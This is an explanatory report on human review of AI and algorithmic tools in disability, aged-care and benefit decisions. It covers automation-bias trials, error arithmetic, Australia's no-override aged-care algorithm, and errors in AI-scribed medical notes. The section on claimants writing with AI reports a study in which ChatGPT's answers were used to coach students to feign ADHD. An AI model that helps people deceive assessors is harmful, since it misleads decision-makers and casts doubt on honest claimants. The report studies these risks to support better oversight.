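The reviewer must also be competent to judge the question and know how the tool tends to fail. Someone who knows that it misses handwritten notes will look for them. General experience protects only partly against the tool's errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested categories that the radiologists believed came from AI. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but 46 per cent when it was wrong. The least experienced chose correctly 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong.

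Even an expert with the whole file and enough time to read it can't correct a tool's errors if the rules don't let them change the result. Reviewers also need to be able to use that power without being penalized. They can be penalized for disagreeing with the tool if they have a target to meet, as the plaintiffs' side alleges happened with nH Predict. The design of a form can also discourage disagreement. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a page of reasons and a supervisor's consent, a reviewer with forty cases to clear will agree more often than the evidence warrants.

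Finally, the review has to come early enough to prevent harm. *FairCare Verification Offers a Human-Centered Path for AI in Medicaid* (Yang, 2026) describes a scenario in which an algorithm denies a wheelchair user's request for care and her health gets worse during the weeks before anyone looks at her appeal. Even if a careful reviewer then approves the care, the approval doesn't undo the harm from the delay.

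### Counting what review achieves

Suppose a tool gets 80 of 1,000 cases wrong. Reviewers correct 30 per cent of those errors, or 24 cases, leaving 56. They also wrongly overturn 2 per cent of the 920 correct results, adding about 18 new errors. The total is now about 74, so paying people to check 1,000 cases has left the organisation with about six fewer errors.

In general, if the tool makes *E* errors in *N* cases, and reviewers catch a share *c* of the errors and wrongly overturn a share *w* of the correct results, then:

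errors left = *E* × (1 − *c*) + (*N* − *E*) × *w*

| Tool's errors per 1,000 | Errors caught | Correct results overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30% | 2% | 74 |
| 80 | 60% | 2% | 50 |
| 80 | 30% | 3% | 84 |
| 40 | 30% | 2% | 47 |

Review may not remain a safeguard as a tool improves. In the last row, the reviewers are as good as in the first, but the tool makes fewer errors and their review now makes its results worse. To offset the errors they introduce, they need to catch 23 per cent of the tool's errors when it makes 80, and 48 per cent when it makes 40.

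Counting errors can understate the benefit of review, though. If the 24 corrected cases were all wrongful denials, the 18 new errors were all wrongful awards, and a wrongful denial does three times as much harm as a wrongful award, review removes 72 units of harm and adds 18. That difference in harm is a reason to focus reviewers' time on denials.

An override rate doesn't show whether review works, though organisations often cite it as proof. In the first row, reviewers overturn about 42 results in 1,000, or 4 per cent. The rate would be the same whether all 42 changes were right, leaving 38 errors, or all were wrong, leaving 122. To tell which is closer to the truth, the organisation needs a sound reference judgement on a sample of both overturned and upheld results. It can also add files with known errors, without telling reviewers, and count how many they catch.

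### Clinicians given faulty advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a tool's output without enough checking. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military. In that review, Parasuraman and Manzey attributed the bias to limited attention, because people who have several things to monitor stop checking the one that is usually fine.

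In a randomised trial in Pakistan, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 physicians six written cases with diagnostic recommendations from GPT-4o (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025). One group got sound recommendations, while for the other the researchers put errors into three of the six. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9 per cent with the sound advice and 73.3 per cent with the faulty set, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI and were free to ignore the advice.

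That is a large effect, but it should be interpreted cautiously. No group worked without AI, so the gap includes the help the second group lost on three cases as well as any harm from being misled. Also, a tool that was wrong half the time would not stay in use for long.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial with a more realistic error rate. The trial tested PulmoFoundation, a model that interprets slides of lung tissue, and the model's displayed answer was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Pathologists' accuracy rose after AI assistance more often than it fell. It fell in 32 observations, and 12 of those met a strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. Those 12 are a tenth of the cases in which the model was wrong. Pathologists can also examine the tissue themselves, whereas a claims reviewer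 may have only a summary.

A tool's advice can improve reviewers' accuracy on average and still mislead them in some cases. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8 per cent of questions correctly unaided and 82.6 per cent with a language model. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) describes an experiment with endocrinology cases in which physicians sometimes followed wrong suggestions and sometimes failed to adopt correct ones.

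### Explanations and citations

Showing reviewers the reasons for a tool's output may not help them catch its errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), in which 457 US hospital clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute breathing failure. Their accuracy was 73 per cent without AI. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, which for instance rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Some clinicians also saw an image showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model. With biased models, the image often highlighted irrelevant features, such as areas of low bone density, which should have been a warning. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with these images, which was not significantly different from the fall without them.

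That study used coloured patches on an X-ray. Current tools give written reasons and sources, which a reviewer can check but which may persuade too well. The 46 physicians judged whether the sources cited by the language model supported its answer. When the model was wrong and they had been right, they kept their own answer 92 per cent of the time if they thought no source supported the model's answer, but only 35 per cent of the time if they thought at least one did. They were also much more likely to accept correct advice when they thought a source supported it (77 per cent against 34). The researchers did not assign support at random, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

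The finding matters for the summaries that SSA plans to add to IMAGEN, which will link to the medical evidence. If a summary says that a claimant "can stand for six hours" and links to a genuine physiotherapy note, an examiner who follows the link confirms that the note exists. But that note may describe one good morning, and the link does not lead the examiner to four other notes that describe bad mornings.

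### What about disability assessors?

No published randomised trial appears to have tested how disability assessors or insurance claims reviewers respond to faulty AI advice. They may respond differently from the clinicians in the experiments because they handle more cases, often never meet the person, and seldom find out whether they were wrong.

The nearest evidence from public officials comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who take calls about possible neglect or abuse see a risk score for the family. For a time, a software fault showed them wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. The staff also had the caller's account and the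 family's records. This was an accident rather than an experiment, but it suggests that officials with their own evidence can catch errors nobody has warned them about.

### Judging before seeing the output

If seeing a tool's answer first distorts a reviewer's judgement, the reviewer could commit to a view beforehand. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026; preprint 2025) tested something close to this in *From tool to teammate*, a randomised trial in which seventy clinicians worked through diagnostic cases. They scored 75 per cent with conventional resources, 85 per cent when a GPT-based system gave its opinion first, and 82 per cent when they gave theirs first and then saw a comparison of the two. The difference between the two orders was not significant. The model alone scored 90 per cent, and *AI Consilium* (2026) notes in its review of such trials that neither way of working together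 was clearly better than that.

Going first did not visibly help in that trial, but the trial mainly measured overall accuracy with a good model, and an agency would care most about the cases in which the model is wrong. Fogliato and colleagues looked more closely at disagreement with the AI in *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, so committing first seems to make people more stubborn as well as more independent.

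Reviewers may also dislike the methods that help them avoid relying on wrong advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tried designs that made 199 people think before accepting AI advice, for example by making them decide first or wait for the advice. The designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing explanations alone, but people rated the most effective designs lowest.

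The larger burden is labour. Even ordinary use of a model can slow people down. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a 2025 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues of treatment decisions by 92 physicians, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher but spent about two minutes longer on each case. An independent reading of a full claim file could take two hours, so 10,000 claims would take 20,000 hours, or about a dozen assessors working full time for a year. That is most of what the agency hoped to save. It makes more sense to require independent judgement only for proposed refusals near a threshold and a random sample of everything else.

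### The case against frequent overrides

Reviewers can make decisions worse by overriding a tool as well as by agreeing with it uncritically. Economists have found this in some settings where later events show who was right. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies that gave managers test-based ratings of applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often hired against the ratings ended up with workers who left sooner. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined bail decisions in a large US city. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm would have when they overrode it. The rest did better, apparently because they made good use of information the algorithm lacked.

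Overrides can also bring back the inconsistency that the tool was supposed to remove. If assessors disagree as widely as the Swiss psychiatrists did, letting each of them change scores freely would reproduce that disagreement. The inconsistency might even be worse than before, because families who know about overrides and argue well are more likely to get one.

These findings are a good argument against overriding a tool on a hunch. They do not transfer directly to disability, where no later event settles who was eligible. The tenth of judges who overrode successfully also show that a ban on overrides would prevent good ones, such as those based on a fact like Meehl's broken leg.

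### Australia's aged-care algorithm

Australia has gone much further than discouraging overrides. Its Support at Home programme, which began on 1 November 2025, pays for older people's care at home. An assessor interviews the person and completes a digital form called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), which includes up to 11 clinical instruments. An algorithm uses the answers to assign one of eight levels of ongoing funding, and a separate algorithm sets the person's priority. An official called an assessment delegate then makes the formal decision. The government does not call these algorithms AI, since they consist of fixed rules.

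Guidance from May 2025 let assessors accept or adjust the result, according to HelloCare (2025). But the assessment manual later issued for the programme's launch allows overrides only to recommend residential care or certain short-term help, such as end-of-life or restorative care, according to papers that the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law. Under the manual, assessors should not use overrides to move someone from level 3 to level 4, for example.

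At a Senate hearing in 2026, independent senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, department official Julia Atkinson replied that the delegate checks that the assessor has completed the tool properly and that it accurately represents the person. On that account, delegates can make an informed review of the inputs but can only approve the output. Assessors' free-text notes help with the support plan, but the algorithm does not use them. If an assessor writes that a woman's husband has started falling when he lifts her, and no coded question covers it, the note cannot affect her funding level. The officials could not say how often delegates had challenged a result.

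The department said it removed discretion because people with similar needs were getting very different support. About 20 to 25 per cent of packages under the old scheme were at level four, the highest, but in some jurisdictions the figure was as high as 60 per cent. Differences between applicants are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The department also cites A$4 billion in unspent funds as evidence that some people had been given more than they needed, but unspent money is as weak an indicator here as it is in the NDIS.

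A problem with the old system does not show that the new one can do without an override. The department's main evidence is a 2023 trial that collected 22,002 assessments. Taylor Fry, the consultancy that reviewed the trial data, thought it prudent to run such a system alongside funding decisions for a period before letting it determine them. Its review expressly excluded the question of whether the system performed well enough to remove the human decision-maker. Taylor Fry also urged the department not to rely on its opinion alone. An earlier trial, in 2022, used actors as the older people, and its assessors did have an override.

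EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises a 26 October 2026 report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. The Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and that public information did not adequately explain how answers produced results. The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme that pursued welfare recipients for false debts. One called for published algorithms, plain-language explanations and a way to seek review, and the other for a body to audit automated decisions. The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests.

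The Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct, and no published figure shows how often they are wrong. By the time of the Senate hearing, people had requested about 800 internal reviews. The department had finished 181 and changed the decision in 24 of them (13 per cent). Like other appeal figures, these do not establish the error rate among people who did not complain. In a submission to a Senate inquiry, the Inspector-General of Aged Care (2026) listed flaws in the IAT, long waits and higher prices among the features of the programme that too often accelerate older people's decline. The submission does not separate out the tool's share of the harm.

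The government has changed its policy in stages. From 29 June 2026, according to training materials described in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*, delegates could return a completed assessment for correction and see the results before and after. Previously, an assessor who noticed a mistake after finalising the form could not edit it. Professor Kathy Eagar, a prominent critic of the tool, called the change a workaround. It does fix data-entry errors, but if every answer is accurate and the level is still wrong, the delegate can help only by getting somebody to alter an accurate answer. An agency should worry more about this than about open overrides, because altered answers hide the disagreement and corrupt the data it needs to improve the algorithm. A recorded override, with a reason, would show the department where its rules fail.

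Around the start of July, the Senate passed an opposition bill to restore human oversight, with the governing Labor Party voting against it. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reports that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised that the government would create its own mechanism instead. On 6 October the department published information about the classification algorithm, though the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use this information to reproduce results. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year. How much the new route helps will depend on whether a frail person or their assessor can request a review before the person has spent months with too little care.

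### When the score is the decision

In the European Union, whether a person or a tool really made a decision has legal consequences. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation might try to avoid the rule by having a person take the final step.

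The EU Court of Justice limited that option in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders a score estimating how likely someone is to repay. A lender refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had produced the score, and SCHUFA gave only general information. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

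The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges were concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender counted as deciding, because the applicant could not use Article 22 against SCHUFA and the lender would usually not know how the score worked.

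The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells an insurer forecasts of how long patients need care. If the insurer's staff nearly always stop paying on the forecast date, the forecast may count as the decision, even if a staff member signs the letter. The ruling gives no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Staff might also follow nearly every forecast because the forecasts are nearly always right, so an insurer would want records showing that staff had examined each patient's evidence.

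Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. The conditions are stricter for health data, where the organisation needs either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, again with safeguards. An EU country could therefore try to legislate for an algorithm like Australia's. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the safeguards must at least give the person the right to human intervention, to express their view and to contest the decision. It is doubtful that review by an official who can correct the answers on a form, but not the result they produce, would meet this requirement.

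## Medical evidence written with generative AI

Every kind of human review described so far assumes that an official can find out from the medical record what the claimant's doctors saw and heard. Clinicians write a growing share of that record with generative AI, and some claimants use it to describe their symptoms. Even an agency that has bought no AI receives this evidence, and it may have no way to recognise it.

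### From a consultation to a note

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinician's note. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) describes one commercial scribe, Suki. Suki takes background information from the patient's health record, transcribes the conversation, and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a note suited to the doctor's specialty. The doctor then edits the draft and signs it.

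Suppose the warehouse worker tells a neurologist, "I can walk to the shop, but then I am in bed for two days." Multiple sclerosis can slur a person's speech, so the software may transcribe the first half correctly and garble the second. Even with a perfect transcript, the model has to select what goes into the note, and *For the record*, a 2026 review of the technology, points out that deciding what to leave out takes judgement. A neurologist's note has a place for how far a patient can walk, but perhaps none for what happens over the next two days. The draft might read, "Mobile independently. Walks to local shops." The neurologist remembers the worker mentioning the shop, so might sign the note without noticing that it omits the two days in bed.

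The note reads well and contains no false statement, but a disability examiner might conclude from it that the worker can get out every day, when the worker says they can do so about twice a week.

*Beyond human ears* notes that an audio-only scribe also misses what the doctor can see, such as body language and visible distress. If the worker has to grip the desk to stand up, the note won't mention it unless the doctor says so aloud or types it in. Some scribes draw on the existing record, so "walks to local shops" could reappear in the note for the next visit.

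Scribes have spread quickly. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (Yang and Graetz, 2026) estimates that 62.6 per cent of the 2,784 US hospitals using Epic's records software had adopted a scribe, or were installing one, by June 2025. Surveys of individual doctors give lower figures. *Physicians' AI use doubles in 3 years*, from Becker's, reports that 28 per cent of doctors in the American Medical Association's 2026 survey used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes. Doximity, an online network for doctors, puts the use of scribes at 29 per cent, up from 20 per cent less than a year earlier. The figures are compatible, because a hospital counts as an adopter even if few of its doctors use the tool. Hospitals in cities and those with stronger finances were more likely to have a scribe, so two claimants' files may differ simply because they went to different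 hospitals.

### Errors in AI notes and human notes

In 2024, 31 physicians at UC Davis Health in California used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and checked 356 of the drafts. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 per cent of these drafts left out something the physician would have included. The physicians found invented content in 11.5 per cent. In 9.3 per cent, the draft included something by accident or attributed it to the wrong person. About 5 per cent had an error that could have seriously harmed the patient if nobody had corrected it.

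The physicians rated severity from 0 to 5 by the risk to the patient, the physician or the health system, so some errors they considered minor could matter a great deal in a disability claim. They gave a 1 to including "irrelevant details" such as a patient's ability to use a computer, but an SSA examiner deciding whether a claimant could move to office work might consider that detail highly relevant. They gave a 3 to leaving out a discussion of home safety and assisted living, which could be the best evidence in a claim for support at home. One draft that got a 4 left out the patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication.

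Attributing a statement to the wrong person can also change what kind of evidence it is. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a heart clinic where a patient mentioned a history of cancer and the AI-generated draft included advice to continue chemotherapy. In a benefit claim, an error like that could make a claimant's own statement look like a doctor's opinion.

These rates apply to drafts, and physicians would have corrected some of the errors before signing, though it is unclear how many. Among the 960 notes with editing data, physicians changed a median of 9 per cent of the words and left 14.9 per cent of the notes unchanged. Leaving a note unchanged isn't proof of carelessness, because the note may have been right. The omission rate is probably too low, because the physicians were checking from memory, typically about four hours after the visit.

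Doctors also leave things out and get things wrong, so AI notes should be compared with the notes doctors would otherwise have written. In the study by Palm and colleagues, whose team included Suki staff, specialists and the AI scribe wrote notes from the same 97 recordings, and reviewers rated them without knowing which were which. A tougher test, by Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration, used 11 AI scribes, 18 clinicians and five simulated visits, according to UW Medicine (2026). NEJM Clinician reports that some of the recordings had accented speech, background noise or speakers wearing masks. The human notes scored higher in all five visits, and the gap was widest in the one with background noise, according to Epocrates.

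*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compares AI and clinician notes for 18 outpatient appointments. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* (Hudon, 2026) summarises a separate comparison of GPT-4 Turbo's and physicians' accounts of hospital stays.

| Measure | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with invented content, 97 recorded visits | 31% | 20% |
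| Thoroughness out of 5, same visits | 4.22 | 3.80 |
| Quality out of 50, simulated visit with background noise | 20.3 | 43.8 |
| Quality out of 40, 18 outpatient appointments | 37.1 | 34.6 |
| Omissions per account of a hospital stay | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inventions per account of a hospital stay | 0.23 | 0.31 |

Sound quality probably explains part of the disagreement. Palm's team excluded recordings that were too poor to transcribe, while Reddy's team made some of theirs difficult on purpose. The studies also tested different products. Recordings of disability claimants may be more like the difficult ones than recordings of the average patient are. The Consortium for Constituents with Disabilities (2026), a coalition of US advocacy groups, told the government in February that developers rarely test whether transcription tools capture what people with speech disabilities say. If the tools do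 worse for these patients, the patients' notes will have more errors than any of the averages above.

Most of this evidence is also about older software. The informatics professor Kensaku Kawamoto said at a workshop in April that newer models had greatly reduced the problem of invented content, according to his slides, *Technical Capabilities and Considerations for the Use of AI* (2026). Hudon reads the literature as showing that invented content has become rarer but omissions persist. An agency cannot apply an error rate from 2024 to a note written this month, but it has good reason to ask what the note might be missing.

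### Psychological reports

Exam boards and schools often rely on a psychologist's report when they decide whether a pupil needs extra time or other support. The report goes further than a visit note because the psychologist interprets test results and recommends what to do. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lockwood, Farmer and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and GPT-4 the same invented test data for four children, who had ADHD, intellectual disability, depression or anxiety. Each of 249 licensed psychologists then rated one human report and one AI report without knowing who had written them. The scores below come from *Are AI Psychological and Psychiatric Reports Accurate?*, an article by NovoPsych, a company that sells AI software for writing such reports.

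| | Human reports | GPT-4 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Readability, out of 5 | 3.77 | 3.75 |
| Summary rated average or better | 65% | 52% |
| Recommendations rated average or better | 55% | 73% |
| Raters comfortable signing the report | 49.6% | 43.1% |
| Raters who preferred it | 49% | 36% |
| Average time to write | 2.5 hours | 91.5 seconds |

The AI reports did well for unedited text from a model that researchers accessed in November 2023. Most of the psychologists would not have been comfortable signing either the AI reports or the human-written ones, which suggests that the human-written reports also had shortcomings. The model did worst on the summary, where the writer has to decide which findings matter and how they fit together.

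None of these scores measures validity. The raters could judge whether a report was clear, well organised and professional, but not whether it was right about the child, because the children were fictional. To test validity, researchers would need real pupils. They could check, for example, whether the pupils recommended for extra time are the ones who need it to show what they know.

Reviewers can prefer the less accurate document. In the study by Palm and colleagues, they preferred the AI notes by 47 per cent to 39 per cent, although they found invented content in more of the AI notes than the others. A reader might well prefer "Walks to local shops" to a longer sentence that mentions two days in bed.

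School psychologists who use AI say they use it for only parts of their work. *AI in Psychoeducational Assessment* reports a survey of 100 school psychologists, all of whom already used AI at work, so it cannot show how common the practice is. Of the 45 who used AI for reports, 69 per cent used it to rewrite sections for clarity and 67 per cent to generate recommendations. None used it to write a whole report, and 94 per cent edited the text. They estimated that they saved 6.3 hours a week. The recommendations may matter most to the pupil, because a school or exam board acts on them.

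### Education plans that change on every attempt

In the United States, a pupil who qualifies for special education gets an individualised education plan, a legally binding document that sets goals and support. Parents, teachers and specialists normally spend several days writing it. In 2025 a Georgetown University team tested the demonstration versions of MagicSchool and Playground IEP, two products that write the plan within seconds from a short description of the pupil. Mian and Obinna report in *Schools Using AI Large Language Models to Meet Special Needs of Students* that they never got the same output twice from the same description.

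Some of the differences between the plans mattered because they changed the support offered, not just the wording. For a ten-year-old Jewish pupil with ADHD, one version of the plan offered a quiet space for prayer and allowed for religious holidays. Another had no section on religious needs and included an instruction for the pupil to attend a monthly cultural and religious discussion group. The software also filled gaps by guessing. For one incomplete description, its output included the assumption that the pupil was in fifth grade.

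The plans' targets, however, varied too little. Most plans counted a goal as met once the pupil succeeded 80 per cent of the time, whatever the skill or the pupil. People who write these plans by hand tend to do the same. Neither the targets nor the support, which varied at random, depended on the pupil's own needs.

The Georgetown team also found signs of bias. MagicSchool's plan for an autistic boy listed strengths in technology and science, but its plan for a girl with an otherwise identical description did not. This is concerning, but the output changed on every attempt, so a difference between two plans could be due to chance. To show that gender caused it, the researchers would need to generate many plans for each description and compare how often the stereotype appeared.

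### Reports for a court

Hudon, a psychiatrist in Montreal, considers the harder case of reports that psychiatrists write for courts. Hudon argues from published studies and professional guidance, and did not test any AI-written reports. Hudon calls omission arguably the most dangerous error, because a report can leave out the one fact that contradicts its conclusion and still seem balanced. AI could index documents, build timelines and write summaries with links to the sources, in Hudon's view, but the psychiatrist should form the final opinion and judge credibility.

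One objection to the restriction is that human experts are unreliable too, as the Swiss studies of work disability showed. Hudon accepts this and says the fair comparison is between two imperfect ways of reasoning. None of the studies in the review compares a model with experienced forensic psychiatrists on this task, so they cannot show that the model would do worse. The better argument for the restriction is that a court can question an expert about how they reached an opinion, and an expert who did not reach it cannot give a useful answer. A claimant who appeals against a refusal also needs the doctor whose opinion the agency relied on to be able to explain how they reached it.

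### What the Social Security Administration wanted to know

SSA's workshop at the National Academies on 6 and 7 April 2026 was about this kind of evidence. According to the National Academies, the agency's questions included how it could tell whether AI had created or manipulated a medical record, what AI might miss or exclude, and how people could use AI to commit or detect disability fraud. The agenda included a session on how an examiner should evaluate a record that AI had influenced. The organisers planned to publish proceedings, but the project page showed none in September 2026.

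Vincent Liu of the US health system Kaiser Permanente said in slides that accompany Kawamoto's that the health record was becoming a "human + AI" document. Kaiser had used AI scribes in more than 20 million visits. Liu suggested labelling AI-assisted records in more detail where the risk is higher (see the next section). He also said that clinicians still review every draft. That may be the policy, but editing data from UC Davis suggest that the amount of review varies a lot. One physician there changed 1.9 per cent of the words on average and another changed 69.3 per cent.

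The risk from scribe errors depends on what the note is evidence for. An MRI scan establishes the warehouse worker's impairment, and a radiologist has reported on it separately, so that evidence doesn't depend on the scribe's note. But the only medical evidence of the worker's exhaustion may be the doctor's note of what the worker said. Scribe errors are therefore likely to do more damage at steps 4 and 5, which concern functional capacity, than at step 2.

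SSA also compares reported symptoms with the rest of the file. The worker may write on the claim form that they need two days in bed after walking to the shop. If the neurologist's note leaves out the days in bed and mentions only that the worker walks to local shops, an examiner could see a contradiction, believe the doctor, and wrongly judge the worker unreliable.

An AI scribe can make an illness look more recent than it is. If a clinic's notes become more thorough when it starts using one, a symptom the patient has complained of for years may first appear in the file that month. Before treating the first mention of a symptom as the start of an impairment, an examiner should find out whether the clinic had changed how it writes notes.

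### Claimants who write with AI

Claimants can use the same technology, and it helps many of them. Long, detailed forms are hardest for people with numb fingers, poor concentration, dyslexia or little energy. The Consortium for Constituents with Disabilities, which is otherwise very critical of AI in health care, acknowledges that these tools can make it easier for disabled people to communicate. A chatbot's questions could also prompt the warehouse worker to describe what happens after the walk to the shop, which the neurologist's note left out.

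But generative AI can also change what the claimant meant. "I find stairs hard" may become "I am unable to climb stairs", and a tired claimant may accept the stronger version because it sounds official. If many people ask the same chatbot to describe fatigue, their forms may share whole phrases. An examiner who repeatedly sees "debilitating exhaustion that significantly impacts daily activities" may start to doubt all the claimants who use it, even if each is describing a real illness. Such phrases also make the form less useful because they leave out the details that distinguish one claimant from another.

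Some people will exaggerate on purpose. In *ChatGPT Helps Students Feign ADHD*, Fuermaier and Niesten collected questions from 22 students about how to fake the condition in an assessment. They used ChatGPT's answers to write a short coaching sheet and tested it in an experiment with 110 participants. The sheet helped, which shows that AI coaching can work. But participants in such a study pretend because the researchers ask them to, so the experiment does not show how many claimants would do the same.

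Examiners can deal with both problems by asking for specific details. They could phone the claimant and ask when they last walked to the shop, what they bought and what they did the next day. A claimant who used AI only to write more clearly can usually answer, and the answers are better evidence than the original paragraph. Claimants who find speaking difficult should be able to reply in writing or through someone they trust.

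### Whether AI detection should count against a claimant

An agency might instead buy software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Examiners are unlikely to recognise AI-written text without it. *When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) reports that 830 participants could barely tell ChatGPT's replies to therapy scenarios from those of professional therapists.

In *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven early detectors wrongly flagged, on average, about 61 per cent of essays that people had written for an English test. Later detectors are much better. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found that the best commercial detector almost never mistook human writing for AI writing, or the reverse, on medium and long passages. Such tests mostly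 use texts written entirely by a person or entirely by AI. A claim form may contain sentences that the claimant dictated, a chatbot tidied and a daughter corrected, and it is not obvious how a detector should classify those.

Even a perfect detector would show only that AI had helped with the writing, but the agency needs to know whether the account is true. If 500 of 10,000 claimants exaggerated, and 80 per cent of them used AI compared with 40 per cent of honest claimants, the detector would correctly flag 400 exaggerators and 3,800 honest claimants as AI users. About nine in ten of the people flagged would therefore be honest. Many of these honest claimants would have used AI because of the disability they were claiming for.

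Labeling evidence as AI-written may also prejudice the reader. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes an experiment in which participants gave human therapy transcripts much lower scores when told that a machine had produced them. The participants were judging warmth, and examiners judging credibility might react differently, so an agency should test how the label affects examiners before adding it to anyone's file.

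For these reasons, a detector's result should not count against a claimant. Detectors are no more useful on doctors' notes, since AI scribes now write so many of the genuine ones. Forged records are a separate problem, and SSA already has a better defence against them. It does not require claimants to supply their own medical records. According to its slides for the National Academies, the agency requests evidence from the medical sources that claimants name, often through an electronic exchange. A record sent directly by the hospital could still be wrong, but the claimant has had no chance to forge it.

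### When several documents repeat one statement

A file can also appear to contain more evidence than it does. Suppose the neurologist's scribe writes that the worker walks to local shops. A family doctor's software copies this into a referral letter, and a rehabilitation clinic's software copies it from the letter into an admission note. The benefit agency then uses AI to summarize the file, and the summary lists three providers as describing the worker as independently mobile. All three descriptions come from half a sentence that the worker said once, but the examiner sees three sources that agree.

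The difference this makes is easy to calculate. The odds that a statement is true, after several independent pieces of evidence, are:

odds after = odds before × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × *L*₃

Each *L* is the probability of that piece of evidence if the statement is true, divided by its probability if the statement is false. Suppose the examiner starts with even odds that the worker can walk to the shop on any day, and each document is three times as likely if that is true as if it is false. One document raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent. Three independent documents would raise them to 27 to 1, or about 96 per cent. But if the second and third documents are copies of the first, the probability stays at 75 per cent. It should be lower if the examiner knows that scribes often drop the second half of such statements.

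Doctors copied each other's notes long before generative AI, but the repeated wording often revealed the copying. A language model rewords the text each time, so the copies look like separate observations. Another problem is that by the time a physician corrects a note, other providers may already have the original and will not receive the correction, according to a doctor quoted by the Consortium for Constituents with Disabilities.

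Checking one model's output with another company's model gives limited protection against errors. If both work from the same faulty transcript, neither can restore what is missing from it. Models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

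An examiner should therefore count separate observations of the claimant rather than documents. To do this, the examiner needs to trace each important statement to the visit where somebody first made it, and to the recording if the clinic has kept one. For the warehouse worker, useful evidence from other sources might include the former employer's attendance records, the sister's account of how many days the worker spent in bed last month, or a physiotherapist's findings from the day after the worker took a long walk.

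## How organisations can review these tools and keep reviewing them

An examiner can trace one claimant's evidence to its source, but only the organisation can measure how often its assessment tool gets cases wrong. It has to keep measuring this because the tool, the records and the law all change. In a sound review cycle, the organisation first defines what the tool is for, then tests it on past cases, runs it silently beside existing practice and pilots it on a small scale. Once the tool is in use, the organisation audits random samples, repeats its tests after any important change (revalidation) and suspends the tool if it makes too many serious errors.

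### Before anyone relies on the tool

Suppose the Social Security Administration (SSA) wants examiners to use AI summaries of medical files when they assess what claimants can still do. Its definition of the permitted use might let examiners search a summary for passages about standing, lifting and use of the hands, but forbid them to refuse a claim because the summary contains nothing that supports it. The National Academy of Social Insurance warns about that second use. If a tool looks only for evidence in favour of an award, an examiner may treat an empty result as a reason to refuse. The definition should also set the highest acceptable rate of serious errors and name an official who can stop the tool. Organisations should set the error limit before they see the results, because afterwards they will be tempted to pick one the tool meets.

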